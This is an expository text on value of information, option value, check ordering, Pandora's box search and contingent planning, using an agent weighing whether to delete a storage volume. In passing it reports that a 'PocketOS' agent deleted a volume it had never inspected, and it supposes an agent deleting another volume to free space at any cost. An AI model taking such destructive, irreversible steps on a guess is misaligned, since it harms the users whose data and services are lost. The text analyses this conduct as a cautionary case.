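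Good's theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which judges an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. Skyrms adapts Newcomb's problem to show this. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in an opaque box if it foresaw that the player would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A transparent box holds $1,000. An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there. The same person should refuse a free look inside before choosing, because they would then take both boxes whatever they saw, and expecting to do so is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

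None of this gives an agent much reason to skip inspecting a volume. A more common problem is that checks usually use resources, and some take time.

### Waiting as a way to learn

Sometimes the agent can learn what it needs only by waiting. Suppose an agent can upgrade a company's database tonight but can't undo the upgrade. The upgrade gains 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise loses 12. Tomorrow the vendor will publish test results that show which outcome to expect, but upgrading then is worth 1 less either way.

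| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Upgrade tonight | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 |
| Wait, read the results, upgrade only if they are good | 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 |
| Wait, learn nothing, upgrade tomorrow | 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 13 = 0.2 |

The quasi-option value is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, here 5.4 − 0.2 = 5.2. It exists because the upgrade is irreversible. If the agent could undo a bad upgrade tomorrow at no loss, upgrading tonight would be worth 6, and the agent would have no reason to wait. Waiting is also only useful if the agent learns something. If it waits until morning but reads nothing new, it ends up with 0.2, less than if it had upgraded tonight. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists the same three ingredients: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

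The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced quasi-option value in 1974, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis that year. They considered wild land, which a government can preserve now and develop later, but can't restore after building on it. Economists had often compared the two options using the expected future benefits of each, which in effect assumes that nobody will learn anything before the later decision. The correct figure for preserving the land is the expected value of whichever option turns out better, which is never less than the higher of the two expected values. This is the same inequality as in Good's proof, and the difference between its two sides is the quasi-option value.

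Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, estimate the option value of preserving land in a partly hypothetical case. Botanists had found a wild perennial relative of corn in a remote mountain range in Mexico. Breeders might use it to produce a cheaper crop, but only if the habitat survived. Fisher and Hanemann put the chance of any benefit at one in four. Although the expected future benefits were higher from developing the land ($3.111 billion) than from preserving it ($0.763 billion), the option value was $0.328 billion. Developing at once would therefore make sense only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by at least that much.

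Quasi-option value is easy to confuse with the net advantage of waiting. In the database example, the quasi-option value is 5.2, but waiting and learning beats upgrading tonight by only 4.2, because the delay costs 1. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, found this confusion in an article by the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had concluded that quasi-option value could be negative. Only the net advantage of waiting can be. If the delay cost 9 instead of 1, waiting and learning would be worth 0.6. The quasi-option value would also be 0.6, since an agent that learned nothing would then do best never to upgrade. Upgrading tonight would still be worth 1.2, so the net advantage of waiting would be −0.6, and the agent should upgrade tonight even though the step is irreversible.

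The 4.2 is also the value of information in the ordinary sense, because it is the difference between the best the agent can do with the results and the best it can do without them. Quasi-option value is the value of the information *given that* the agent waits. Fisher and Hanemann prove that quasi-option value is never smaller than the ordinary value, so an agent that used it to decide how much to spend on the test results could spend more than they are worth.

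Investors face the same choice when they can build a factory now or wait to see which way prices move. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck analysed that problem in a 1994 book, treating the chance to invest like a financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that the two models are formally equivalent. The option to postpone and the information gained in the meantime are valuable only together, because the investor must learn something while still free to act on it.

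### When only acting gives the answer

So far, the information has arrived whether or not the agent acts. Freeman, and independently the economists J. R. Miller and F. Lad, pointed out that sometimes only the irreversible step yields the information. The agent then learns nothing by waiting, and the chance to learn is a reason to act. Fisher and Hanemann accept this in their 1985 paper and call it dependent learning. For example, an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field off the California coast holds enough oil.

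Often the agent can test a step by taking a small part of it first. Suppose the vendor publishes nothing, but the agent can upgrade a tenth of the database tonight and see whether it works. Upgrading that tenth has an expected utility of 0.12. If it works, the agent upgrades the rest tomorrow, which adds 0.6 × 8.1 = 4.86. The total is 4.98, far more than upgrading everything tonight (1.2) or waiting without learning (0.2). The total would fall to 3.3 if the agent had to upgrade half the database to get an answer, and to 1.2 if it had to upgrade all of it, because the answer would come too late to use.

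How much an agent should risk therefore depends on how much it learns from a small step. Freeman assumed that any amount of development reveals everything. Fisher and Hanemann reply that an intermediate amount may be best if information comes more gradually. They also doubt that learning often depends on development in environmental decisions, because a biologist can study a forest's plants without cutting it down. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* adds that some of the standard conclusions about option value need modifying when development can be partial.

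The agent can query which service uses the "data-old" volume, so it has no excuse for deleting the volume to see what breaks. A small trial makes sense when no such query exists and losing the part it risks would be acceptable.

### Estimating the value with a language model

An agent built on a language model rarely comes with a table of probabilities. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have the model supply them, in a method for deciding whether to ask a user another question or to commit to an answer. The method goes through these steps:

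1. The model lists what the user might want, or which illness a patient might have, and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. For each possibility, it predicts how the user would answer each question. A program combines these predictions into a probability for each answer.
4. The model imagines receiving each answer in turn and revises its probabilities.
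5. The program works out the expected utility of the best action before and after each answer, applies the formula for the value of information, and subtracts the cost of asking.

If any question has a positive net value, the agent asks the one with the highest and starts again. Otherwise it commits. The method looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that are useful together but worthless alone. The researchers, not the model, set the utilities and the cost of a question.

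Dong and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since superseded. In a game of Twenty Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1. In a medical version, it had to work out which of 15 conditions a patient had, starting from real conversations between doctors and patients, for a reward of 10. In the third task, it had to predict which of three flights a user would prefer, given the user's five earlier choices. In the fourth, it shopped on a simulated website from requests the researchers had made vague, for example by shortening "a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" to "a t-shirt".

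The main baseline was an agent that asks questions until its confidence in an answer passes a threshold. Two games with a penalty of 0.05 per question show the difference. In the medical game, the model was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions. An agent with a 90% threshold would have stopped there, with the wrong diagnosis. The estimated value of another question was still 0.70, so the VoI agent kept going and changed its answer to constipation. In the animal game, the VoI agent stopped after eight questions, when it was only 55% confident of the correct answer, an alpaca. The threshold agent would have asked nine more questions to confirm it. A threshold doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be, so a threshold agent that is 99.5% sure about "data-old" would delete it without checking.

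The overall results are good but less uniform than this pair suggests. Dong and colleagues report that the VoI agent matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. With GPT-4.1 and a question cost of 0.01, it scored 14.14 on the two guessing games combined, against 11.49 for the best threshold, but an agent that always asked the maximum number of questions scored 14.40. When questions cost 0.05, the VoI agent scored about 9.1, against 8.3 for the best fixed number of questions. It did well at predicting flights, where it asked fewer questions than its closest rivals. On the shopping task at the higher cost, it did slightly worse than an agent that asked nothing.

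For Gemini, Dong and colleagues also varied the cost of a question in the guessing games.

| Cost per question | VoI agent | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (asking nothing) |

(Another table in the paper gives the VoI agent 4.05 instead of 5.01 at a cost of 0.05, so the exact margins are uncertain.) The result in the last row should not occur if the model's estimates are right, because an agent that asks only when a question is worth more than its cost can't expect to do worse than one that never asks. Gemini must have overestimated what it would gain from the answers. Good's theorem guarantees an expected improvement according to the agent's own probabilities, and when those are wrong the agent can incur the cost of questions that don't help it. Dong and colleagues found that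 the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnoses.

No task in these experiments risked a loss like losing a company's database. A wrong guess earned nothing. For "data-old", someone would have to tell the agent that a wrong deletion means a loss of 1,000, and the agent would have to estimate the very small probability that a live service uses it. If the agent judged that probability to be 0.0005 instead of 0.005, it would value the file search at 0 instead of 3.5 and skip it. The calibration tests of Dong and colleagues grouped probabilities into bands as wide as 0 to 0.2, so they don't show whether a model can distinguish one in 200 from one in 2,000.

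An agent often doesn't need a precise estimate. If the agent would otherwise delete the volume, a perfect check is worth 1,000 times the chance that a service uses the volume. If the attachment query costs 0.01, it is worth running whenever that chance is above one in 100,000. An agent that found the volume a minute ago, and knows only its name, can't reasonably put the chance lower than that.

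## Putting several checks in order and deciding when to stop

Deleting a volume safely can take several checks. Suppose an agent may delete "data-old" only if no scheduled job reads it, the company has another copy of its contents, and no retention rule requires the company to keep it. If any check finds a reason to keep the volume, the agent calls off the deletion and can skip the remaining checks. The order of the checks doesn't affect the final decision, but it does affect how much work the agent does to reach it.

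### When any failed check calls off the step

Suppose the three checks are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances for the others.

| Check | Cost | Chance of failure | Cost divided by chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled jobs | 1 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Other copy | 5 | 0.30 | 16.7 |
| Retention rules | 2 | 0.10 | 20 |

The best order runs the checks by rising ratio of effort to chance of failure, which puts the other copy first, then the retention rules, then the scheduled jobs. It starts with the check that takes the most effort, but its average effort is only 5 + 0.70 × 2 + 0.70 × 0.90 × 1 = 7.03. Running the checks from least to most effort gives the highest average of all six possible orders. The agent then always looks at the scheduled jobs, goes on to the retention rules 98% of the time, and reaches the other copy 88% of the time, for an average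 of 1 + 0.98 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.90 × 5 = 7.37.

Sorting checks by this ratio, lowest first, always gives the best order. If two neighbouring checks have costs *c*₁ and *c*₂ and failure chances *q*₁ and *q*₂, then once the agent reaches the pair, running check 1 first costs *c*₁ + (1 − *q*₁)*c*₂ on average, and running check 2 first costs *c*₂ + (1 − *q*₂)*c*₁. The first figure is lower exactly when *c*₁/*q*₁ is lower than *c*₂/*q*₂. Swapping the two doesn't affect the average cost of any other check, because the agent is as likely as before to reach the pair and to get past it. Any order that isn't sorted by ratio contains a neighbouring pair in the wrong order. Swapping that pair lowers the average total cost, and repeated swaps lead to the sorted order.

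*Time-critical testing and search problems* (Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues, 2021) credits the rule to Mitten (1960), Boothroyd (1960) and Kadane (1969), who discovered it independently. It also proves that running checks at the same time never lowers the expected cost, so the only reason to do it is to save time. Running all three checks at once would always cost 8.

A good order often saves little. If each failure chance in the table were a tenth as large, the ratio order would cost 7.90 and cheapest-first 7.94. An agent whose checks nearly always pass can run them in any convenient order.

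Sometimes one good result is enough, as when any of several administrators can approve a step. The agent should then order its checks by the ratio of cost to chance of *success*, lowest first. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025), a review of the field, also gives the rule for cases that require more than one good result but not all of them. Suppose a step needs approval from two of three colleagues, who would independently say yes with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and each question costs the same. The agent should first ask the colleague with probability 0.5. If that colleague says yes, it should next ask the one most likely to approve, and if no, the one most likely to refuse. Two questions are then usually enough. The agent asks 2.15 questions on average, compared with 2.47 if it begins with the colleague most likely to approve.

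### Dependent checks and forced orders

The ratio rule can put checks in a poor order when they are not independent. Suppose the agent can also read the company's backup log, which costs 2 and nearly always agrees with the check for another copy. Both checks have low ratios, so an agent following the rule would run one right after the other, even though the second is very unlikely to find a problem once the first has passed.

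Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order for dependent checks is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. One known algorithm guarantees an order that takes at most four times the minimum effort. For a single deletion with six checks, the difficulty of finding the best order hardly matters, because a program can try all 720 possible orders. It is harder to know how the results depend on one another.

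One form of dependence leaves the rule almost unchanged. If the agent has to find and inspect the one service that is filling the disk, it should divide the effort of inspecting each service by the probability that it is the one responsible, then work from the lowest ratio to the highest.

Some checks can't start until others have finished. Suppose the agent could ask the volume's owner, who would object half the time. Asking takes 1 unit of effort, but the agent must first look up the owner, which takes another unit and can never call off the deletion by itself. The lookup's ratio of effort to chance of failure is therefore infinite. If the agent applies the rule to each step separately, the lookup goes after the other checks and the question goes last. The four checks and the lookup then take 8.26 units on average. If the agent treats the lookup and the question as a single check that takes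 2 units and fails half the time, the ratio is 4 and the pair goes first, which reduces the average to 5.52.

Algorithms that group checks this way find the best order quickly if each check has at most one immediate prerequisite. With arbitrary prerequisites, the problem is again NP-hard.

### Checks that are worth making only together

The ratio rule assumes that the agent will keep checking until something fails. It doesn't determine whether the checks are worth making, and applying the value-of-information formula to each check on its own can give the wrong answer.

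Suppose a step gains 10 if two conditions both hold and loses 20 otherwise. Each condition holds with probability one half, independently of the other. Acting without checking has an expected utility of 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 20 = −12.5, so the agent would do nothing and get 0. If the agent checks one condition and it holds, acting has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so the agent would still do nothing. Neither result of the check can change the decision, so either check alone is worth 0. Doing both checks is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, because the agent can then act only in the quarter of cases where both conditions hold.

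An agent that looks only one check ahead would therefore never start, even though the second check would be worth 5 once the first check showed that its condition held. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton note in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* that decision analysts have nevertheless relied on looking one test ahead, because an exact answer requires considering every possible sequence of tests.

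The order can also determine whether checking is worthwhile. Suppose one of the two checks uses up 1 unit of the gain and the other uses up 2, and the second check is needed half the time. Running the 1-unit check first uses 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 units on average, which leaves a net gain of 0.5. Running the 2-unit check first uses 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 units, which is the whole gain.

For a step that needs every condition on a list, the agent can avoid the mistake by comparing the value of the complete plan, "run the checks in ratio order and act if all pass", with the value of doing nothing. This may miss a better plan that skips some checks, but comparing every possible set of checks soon becomes impractical, since 20 checks form more than a million sets.

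### Choosing among several options

An agent that needs disk space may have several places to find it but need only one. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a general version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). A searcher called Pandora faces several closed boxes, each with a prize of unknown value. She knows how likely each possible prize is and what it costs to open each box, and she learns nothing about one box by opening another. She opens boxes one at a time, can stop whenever she likes, and keeps the best prize she has found. She can't take a prize without opening its box.

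A plan for Pandora could be very complicated, because the choice of the next box might depend on everything found so far. Weitzman proved that one number per box is enough. The reservation value of a box is the sure payoff at which Pandora would be indifferent between taking that payoff and paying to open the box. For a box with prize *X* and opening cost *c*, it is the number *z* that satisfies

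*c* = E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the prize exceeds *z*, counting the excess as 0 when the prize is below *z*. Pandora should keep opening the closed box with the highest reservation value until her best prize is at least as high as the reservation value of every box still closed.

*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) simplifies Weitzman's own example of two research projects by leaving out the time each project takes. The same numbers could apply to an agent looking for disk space. Clearing a cache would free 55 or 100 gigabytes. Deleting "data-old" would free 240 gigabytes if nothing uses it, but something probably does, in which case the agent gets nothing from it.

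| | Cache | "data-old" |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | 55 or 100, equally likely | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 |
| Cost of inspecting | 15 | 20 |
| Average prize minus cost | 62.5 | 28 |
| Reservation value | 70 | 140 |

Solving 0.5 × (100 − *z*) = 15 gives the cache a reservation value of 70, and solving 0.2 × (240 − *z*) = 20 gives the volume 140. The agent should therefore inspect the volume, "data-old", first, even though the cache has a lower inspection cost, has a higher average prize and is certain to yield something. Starting with the volume is worth 78 on average, compared with 75 for starting with the cache. If the volume turns out to be unused, the agent can stop without inspecting the cache. Starting with the cache never saves an inspection, because even a result of 100 is below the volume's reservation value, so the agent would go on to inspect the volume.

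A box's low prizes don't affect its place in the order, because Pandora can decline a bad prize after seeing it. A box is therefore worth opening early if it has a fair chance of ending the search. When every box contains either the same prize *R* or nothing, the reservation value is *R* − *c*/*p*, where *p* is the chance of the prize. Opening boxes from the highest reservation value down is then the same as opening them from the lowest ratio of cost to chance of success up, which is the rule for checks where one success is enough.

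Weitzman warned that the result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the agent has time for only one inspection, it should choose the cache, because 62.5 is more than 28. The order can also change if the boxes are related. For example, if the same script created ten volumes, finding that one is in use makes it more likely that the others are too. Weitzman thought it plausible that such informative boxes should come earlier, but found no simple rule for them.

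### Taking an option without inspecting it

In the Pandora's box problem, the searcher must open a box before taking what is in it. Software agents can usually act on something without inspecting it first. The PocketOS agent, for example, deleted a volume it had never looked at. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) drops the inspection requirement and shows that this can change which option the agent should inspect first.

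In Doval's example, two schools have admitted a student, who can visit each one to find out how good a match it is. Each visit lowers the student's payoff by 0.25. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5, with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. School B is worth 0 or 3, with equal probability. The reservation values are 4 for A and 2.5 for B, so a student who must visit a school before attending it should visit A first. The expected payoffs, including the reductions for visits, are as follows.

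| Plan | Must visit before attending | May attend without visiting |
|---|---|---|
| Visit A first | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Visit B first | 2.50 | 2.63 |
| Attend A without visiting either | Not allowed | 2.50 |

When the student can accept an option unseen, the best plan is to visit B first. If B turns out to be worth 0, the student can skip the visit to A and accept it, since A is worth at least 1. If B is worth 3, the student visits A to see whether it is worth 5. Visiting A first would not save a visit, because B is too risky to accept unseen.

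Doval also defines a backup value for each option, which is the sure payoff at which the student would be indifferent between inspecting the option and taking it unseen. School A's backup value is 2. If A were the only school, the student should attend it unseen when the alternative is worth less than 2, visit it when the alternative is worth between 2 and 4, and otherwise take the alternative.

The backup value depends on the low end of the prizes, which does not affect the reservation value, and this difference matters for irreversible steps. In the earlier calculation for "data-old", deletion gained 10 but lost 1,000 with probability 0.005, and the attachment query cost 0.01. The backup value is −998 and the reservation value is 9.99. The agent should delete the volume without running the query only if its alternative is worse than −998, and should leave the volume alone without running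 the query only if its alternative is better than 9.99.

With more than two options, the best order may depend on what the agent finds. Suppose the student has already visited a third school, C. If C is worth nothing, visiting B next is still best, but if C is worth 1.8, visiting A next is better, by 2.66 to 2.63. (Doval uses 1.5 instead of 1.8, but at that value the two orders tie.) Ranking the schools by a single number each, fixed in advance, therefore can't give both orders.

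### How close simple rules come

Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, proved that finding the best plan is NP-hard when inspection is optional. They also showed that there is always a best plan that consists of a list of options to inspect in order, with a threshold for each. If an option meets its threshold, the agent switches to Weitzman's rule for everything that remains. If none does, the agent takes the last option on the list unseen. In Doval's example the list is B and then A, and the threshold for B is 3. Finding the right list is the hard part, but Fu and colleagues give an algorithm that gets as close to the best payoff as the user wants, though getting closer takes more computing time.

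Much cruder methods also have guarantees. *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Beyhaghi and Kleinberg, 2019) compares two simple plans. One follows Weitzman's rule and never takes an option unseen, and the other inspects nothing and takes the option with the highest average value. The first earns at least as much as the best possible plan gets from options it inspects, and the second earns at least as much as the best plan gets from options it takes unseen. The better of the two therefore earns at least half as much as the best plan.

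Beyhaghi and Kleinberg improve on this with plans that fix in advance which options the agent will inspect and which it will only take unseen. At most one option needs to be in the second group, so a program can quickly compare all the possibilities. They proved that the best such plan achieves at least 63% of the optimum, and at least 80% when there are two options. According to Beyhaghi and Cai, an earlier paper on wireless networks, little known in the field, had already proved the 80% guarantee for any number of options. In Doval's example, the best plan of this kind is to visit A first, which achieves 98% of the optimum.

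These percentages are of little use to an agent that might destroy data, because the guarantees assume that no prize is worth less than zero. Under that assumption, the worst result of taking an option unseen is a wasted opportunity. When a wrong choice can lose 1,000, an agent has to include that loss in its own calculation instead of relying on a general guarantee.

An agent can often choose between a quick look, such as reading a volume's name and size, and a thorough inspection, such as going through its files. In *The Pandora's Box Problem with Sequential Inspections*, Aouad, Ji and Shaposhnik (2025) study a version of the problem where Pandora can partly open a box for a lower fee to get a hint about the prize. She must open the box fully before taking the prize, but she can do that without a partial look first.

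A cheap look can make a losing search profitable. In one of their examples, there are many boxes, and each costs 100 to open and is equally likely to hold 110 or nothing. Opening boxes blindly loses money on average. If a nearly free look reveals whether a box holds the prize, Pandora can look until she finds a full one and open only that, for a profit of almost 10.

But whether the cheap look should come first can depend on what Pandora already has. In another example, a single box holds a prize of 2 with probability 0.01, and otherwise a prize drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Opening it costs 1/3, and a look that reveals only whether the prize is 2 costs 1/300. If Pandora has nothing yet, she should open the box at once, because it is worth opening whatever the look reveals. If she already has a prize of 1, only a prize of 2 would be an improvement. Opening the box without looking would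 cost 1/3 for an expected gain of 0.01, while looking first and opening it only if the prize is 2 would cost about 0.007 on average for the same expected gain.

Aouad and colleagues prove that this problem is also NP-hard. Choosing what to inspect next, and how thoroughly, is difficult, but deciding when to stop remains simple. Each closed box has one threshold for full opening and another for a partial look, and a partly opened box has a threshold that depends on what the partial look revealed. Pandora should stop exactly when her best prize is at least as high as every remaining threshold. An agent can therefore tell whether to continue even if it has inspected its options in a poor order.

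In simulated problems small enough to solve exactly, the thresholds determined the best action in more than 92% of situations on average. Choosing in advance whether to start each box with a partial look or a full opening also gave results very close to the optimum. Every plan in the simulations used the true probabilities, which an agent on a live system would have to estimate. Researchers have since tested how well language models choose in a Pandora's box task when the odds are known.

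## Writing a plan that leaves commitments until the facts are in

An agent can choose the right checks and still make them too late if its plan allows a deletion to happen first. In the 1970s, researchers in automated planning found a way to write plans that fix the order of steps only where necessary, and later work added steps that gather information. Together, these methods can ensure that a check comes before a deletion, but only if the description of the deletion includes what the agent must know first.

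### Leaving the order open

A planner that builds its plan as a list has to put one step before another even when it has no reason to. A well-known puzzle with toy blocks shows the problem. Block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A planner that finishes one half of the goal before starting the other has to undo the first half. If it puts A on B first, it has to take A off again to move B. If it puts B on C first, it has to take both off A before it can move A. The solution mixes the two halves by moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

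*The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (Sacerdoti, 1975) represents a plan as a partial ordering, which puts some steps before others and leaves the rest open. *Generating Project Networks* (Tate, 1977) describes the principle that a planner should order two steps only where the purpose of the plan requires it. Sacerdoti's program, NOAH, still had to choose an order when two steps interfered with each other, and it never revised that choice. Tate's planner, NONLIN, could try the alternatives.

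The same principle works for details other than order. *Planning with Constraints* (Stefik, 1981) describes least commitment as deferring decisions for as long as possible. Stefik's program MOLGEN planned gene-cloning experiments, including one to make bacteria produce rat insulin. That plan needed a bacterium and a compatible vector, a DNA molecule that carries the gene into the bacterium. MOLGEN could record the compatibility requirement without naming either one, then narrow the choice as other parts of the plan added requirements. Similarly, an agent that needs to store a copy of a volume can note that the location must have enough room and must survive the volume's deletion, and choose the location later.

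### A plan for the storage volume

Suppose "data-old" belongs to an old reporting service that is still running. The user wants more free disk space, a full copy of the data somewhere else, and a note saying whether any customers used the service in the past month. The agent has four steps available.

| Step | What it needs | What it brings about |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect: read the service's request log | Nothing | The agent knows whether customers use the service |
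| Stop the service | Nothing | Nothing writes to the volume |
| Snapshot: copy the volume elsewhere | The volume exists and nothing writes to it | A full copy exists |
| Delete the volume | The volume exists | Space is free, and the volume no longer exists |

The log is on another server, so the agent can read it at any time. Restoring the data from the copy would take hours and leave customers without their reports, so the deletion still counts as irreversible.

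The planner begins with two dummy steps. "Start" supplies every fact that is true at the outset, and "finish" needs everything the user asked for. The planner then works backwards from "finish". Only "delete" frees space, so the planner adds it to the plan along with a causal link, a record that one step supplies a condition another step needs. It carries on until every condition has a supplier:

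- "delete" supplies free space to "finish"
- "snapshot" supplies the full copy to "finish"
- "inspect" supplies the facts for the user's note to "finish"
- "stop" supplies a volume that nothing writes to, which "snapshot" needs
- "start" supplies the volume's existence to both "snapshot" and "delete"

In each link, the step that supplies a condition comes before the step that uses it. A link is threatened if another step could destroy the condition between the two. Here "delete" threatens the link from "start" to "snapshot", because the agent can't copy a volume that no longer exists. The planner can remove a threat by putting the threatening step before the step that supplies the condition or after the step that uses it. Nothing can come before "start", so "delete" has to come after "snapshot".

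The plan is now complete. The agent must stop the service, take the snapshot and delete the volume, in that order, and it can inspect the log at any point. The plan therefore allows four of the 24 possible orders of these steps. In one of them, the agent inspects the log last and finds out that customers were using the volume it has already deleted. The planner has made no error, because all four orders give the user everything on the list.

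### What the agent has to know

The plan allows the dangerous order, "delete" before "inspect", because "delete" has no precondition that "inspect" satisfies. Pryor and Collins, in *Planning for Contingencies* (1996), list the assumptions behind early planners of this kind: the planner knows everything relevant about the starting state, every action has a predictable outcome, and nothing changes except through the planner's own actions. Under these assumptions the planner never has to check anything, so there was no reason to include such a precondition.

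In 1985, the computer scientist Robert Moore set out what an agent must know to act. Golden (1998), in *Leap Before You Look*, summarises his account as two knowledge preconditions. First, the agent needs a description of the action that it can follow without learning anything more, such as "dial 31-24-15" rather than "dial the safe's combination". Second, it must know that the action will achieve its goal. The PocketOS agent met the first condition because it had the volume's identifier, but it had only guessed what the deletion would do.

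Moore's second condition protects only what is stated in the goal. An agent whose only goal is to free space knows that deleting a large volume will achieve it. Someone therefore has to write the concern for customers into the plan, most obviously as a precondition on "delete" that no customers use the service.

In an ordinary planner, that precondition would make things worse. A planner may satisfy a condition by making it true, and a service that the agent has stopped has no users. The planner would draw the causal link from "stop" to "delete", treat the condition as met, and never check the log to establish it. Tate's 1977 paper describes a type of condition, USEWHEN, that avoids this by ruling out a step unless the condition is true beforehand.

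Oren Etzioni and colleagues introduced a planning language called UWL in 1992. As Pryor and Collins explain, it has three kinds of precondition. The planner can meet a "satisfy" condition by acting or by observing. To meet a "find-out" condition, it must learn whether something is true. Under a "hands-off" condition, it must not change the fact in question. UWL also lets a planner distinguish effects that change the world from effects that only report on it.

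The two groups disagreed about whether an agent should ever learn a fact by forcing it to be true. Etzioni's group would allow this only when the plan needs the change for some other purpose. Pryor and Collins thought the restriction unnecessary, and for some facts they are right, because an agent that has to know a door is shut can shut it. For a live service the restriction is essential, but it would still allow the agent to stop the service here, because this plan has another reason to do so.

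"Hands-off" would close the gap, but it would also forbid the agent from ever stopping the service. Golden's planner PUCCINI uses a language with a label that fits better, "initially", which refers to how things stood when the agent received its goal. An agent can't satisfy an "initially" condition by changing the fact, since that only hides the original value. Once it has learned that value, it may change the fact. Golden's example is a request to find the file currently named "paper.tex" and rename it.

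The precondition on "delete" can now require the agent to know that customers were not using the service when the task began. Only "inspect" supplies that knowledge, so the planner adds a causal link from "inspect" to "delete". This rules out the order in which "delete" came before "inspect" and leaves three others. If the agent had no log and could see only who was connected at that moment, stopping the service first would spoil the observation. The planner would then treat "stop" as a threat and move it after "inspect", leaving a single order.

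A causal link guards only against the plan's own steps. If a colleague puts the service back into use after the agent has read the log, the link stays in place and the agent goes ahead with the deletion.

### Plans that branch

So far the plan works only if the log shows no customers. A contingent plan also includes steps for when the log shows customers. Mark Peot and David Smith's planner CNLP (1992) handled this with special observation steps, each with several possible results and a branch of the plan for each. Pryor and Collins object that this ties each observation to one source of uncertainty. For example, a tossed coin can land on heads, tails or its edge, while a coin tipped over from its edge can land only on heads or tails, so CNLP would need a different observation step for looking at the coin in each case.

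Their own planner, Cassandra, makes the decision a step in its own right. For the storage volume it would go roughly as follows:

1. The planner finds that "delete" relies on an uncertain fact, namely that customers don't use the service. It treats the plan so far as the branch for that case.
2. It makes a second copy of the goal for the case where customers do use the service. Nothing in this branch may rely on the service being unused. Suppose the planner finds that clearing a cache would free enough space.
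3. It adds a step called "decide", with two rules: delete the volume if nobody uses the service, and clear the cache if somebody does.
4. "Decide" has a precondition of its own, which is to know whether customers use the service. The planner satisfies it as it would any other condition, by adding "inspect" and a causal link.

The knowledge precondition is now attached to the choice between branches, and "delete" comes after the choice. This lets one inspection serve several decisions, and it means the planner adds an inspection only where the result affects what the agent should do.

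Cassandra returns a plan only if it can achieve the goal in every branch. If there were no cache to clear, it would find no plan, although the sensible plan is to leave the volume alone and tell the user that the disk is still full. Peot and Smith's example of this problem is a trip to a ski resort when snow may have blocked the only road. Pryor and Collins suggest letting a branch end in failure at a high fixed penalty, so that the planner accepts failure only when it has to.

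The penalty should not be set too high. In another of Pryor and Collins's examples, Pat needs $50 to bet on a horse and can either ask Chris for a loan or rob a shop. A planner that must succeed in every branch and ignores the downsides of its actions will plan the robbery in case Chris refuses. Similarly, an agent told to free disk space no matter what could plan to delete some other volume in its second branch.

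The number of branches can also grow quickly. Ten uncertain yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, and Cassandra might have to plan for each combination from scratch. Pryor and Collins admit that their program is too slow for practical use and can't merge branches that end in the same steps. If the plan were to open a combination safe and use the money inside for an evening out, Cassandra would plan the same evening again for every number that might open the safe. Irreversible steps often need far fewer branches. If failing any one of ten checks cancels a deletion, and the agent always does the same thing after cancelling, the plan needs only eleven branches.

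Another way to avoid the growth is to plan only as far as the next check, run it, and then plan the rest using the result. Agents built on language models can work this way. An agent that does this risks acting before it has considered what later parts of the task will need.

### Postponing the act as well as the choice

The "commitment" in "least commitment" is a choice inside the planner, such as which of two steps to put first, rather than a step that closes off other options. A program can reverse such a choice by searching again, and nothing outside the program has changed. Veloso and Stone (1995), in *FLECS*, treat early or late commitment as a question of efficiency. They found that planners that commit early solve some problems faster, especially when it is hard to choose which action to use, while least-commitment planners work well when goals interfere with each other. Neither result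 addresses when an agent should delete something. A planner that fixes the order of every step at once may produce a safe plan, and the least-commitment plan for "data-old" at first allowed the agent to delete before looking.

Putting off choices can make an agent take irreversible steps sooner. Krebsbach, Olawsky and Gini tested this in *Sensing and Deferral in Planning* (1992) with a simulated robot that had to close three toolboxes and bolt each one shut. Each bolt needed a wrench of the right size, the wrenches were in the boxes, and the robot might have to measure a bolt to learn its size. The planner deferred any choice that depended on an unknown size. Under one strategy, as soon as a measurement was needed, the robot carried out all the steps planned before the measurement and then measured the bolt. Sometimes it bolted a box shut and later found that the box held a wrench it needed.

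The researchers counted a run as a success if the robot never had to undo a step it had taken too early.

| Bolt sizes unknown at the start | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 3 | 37% |

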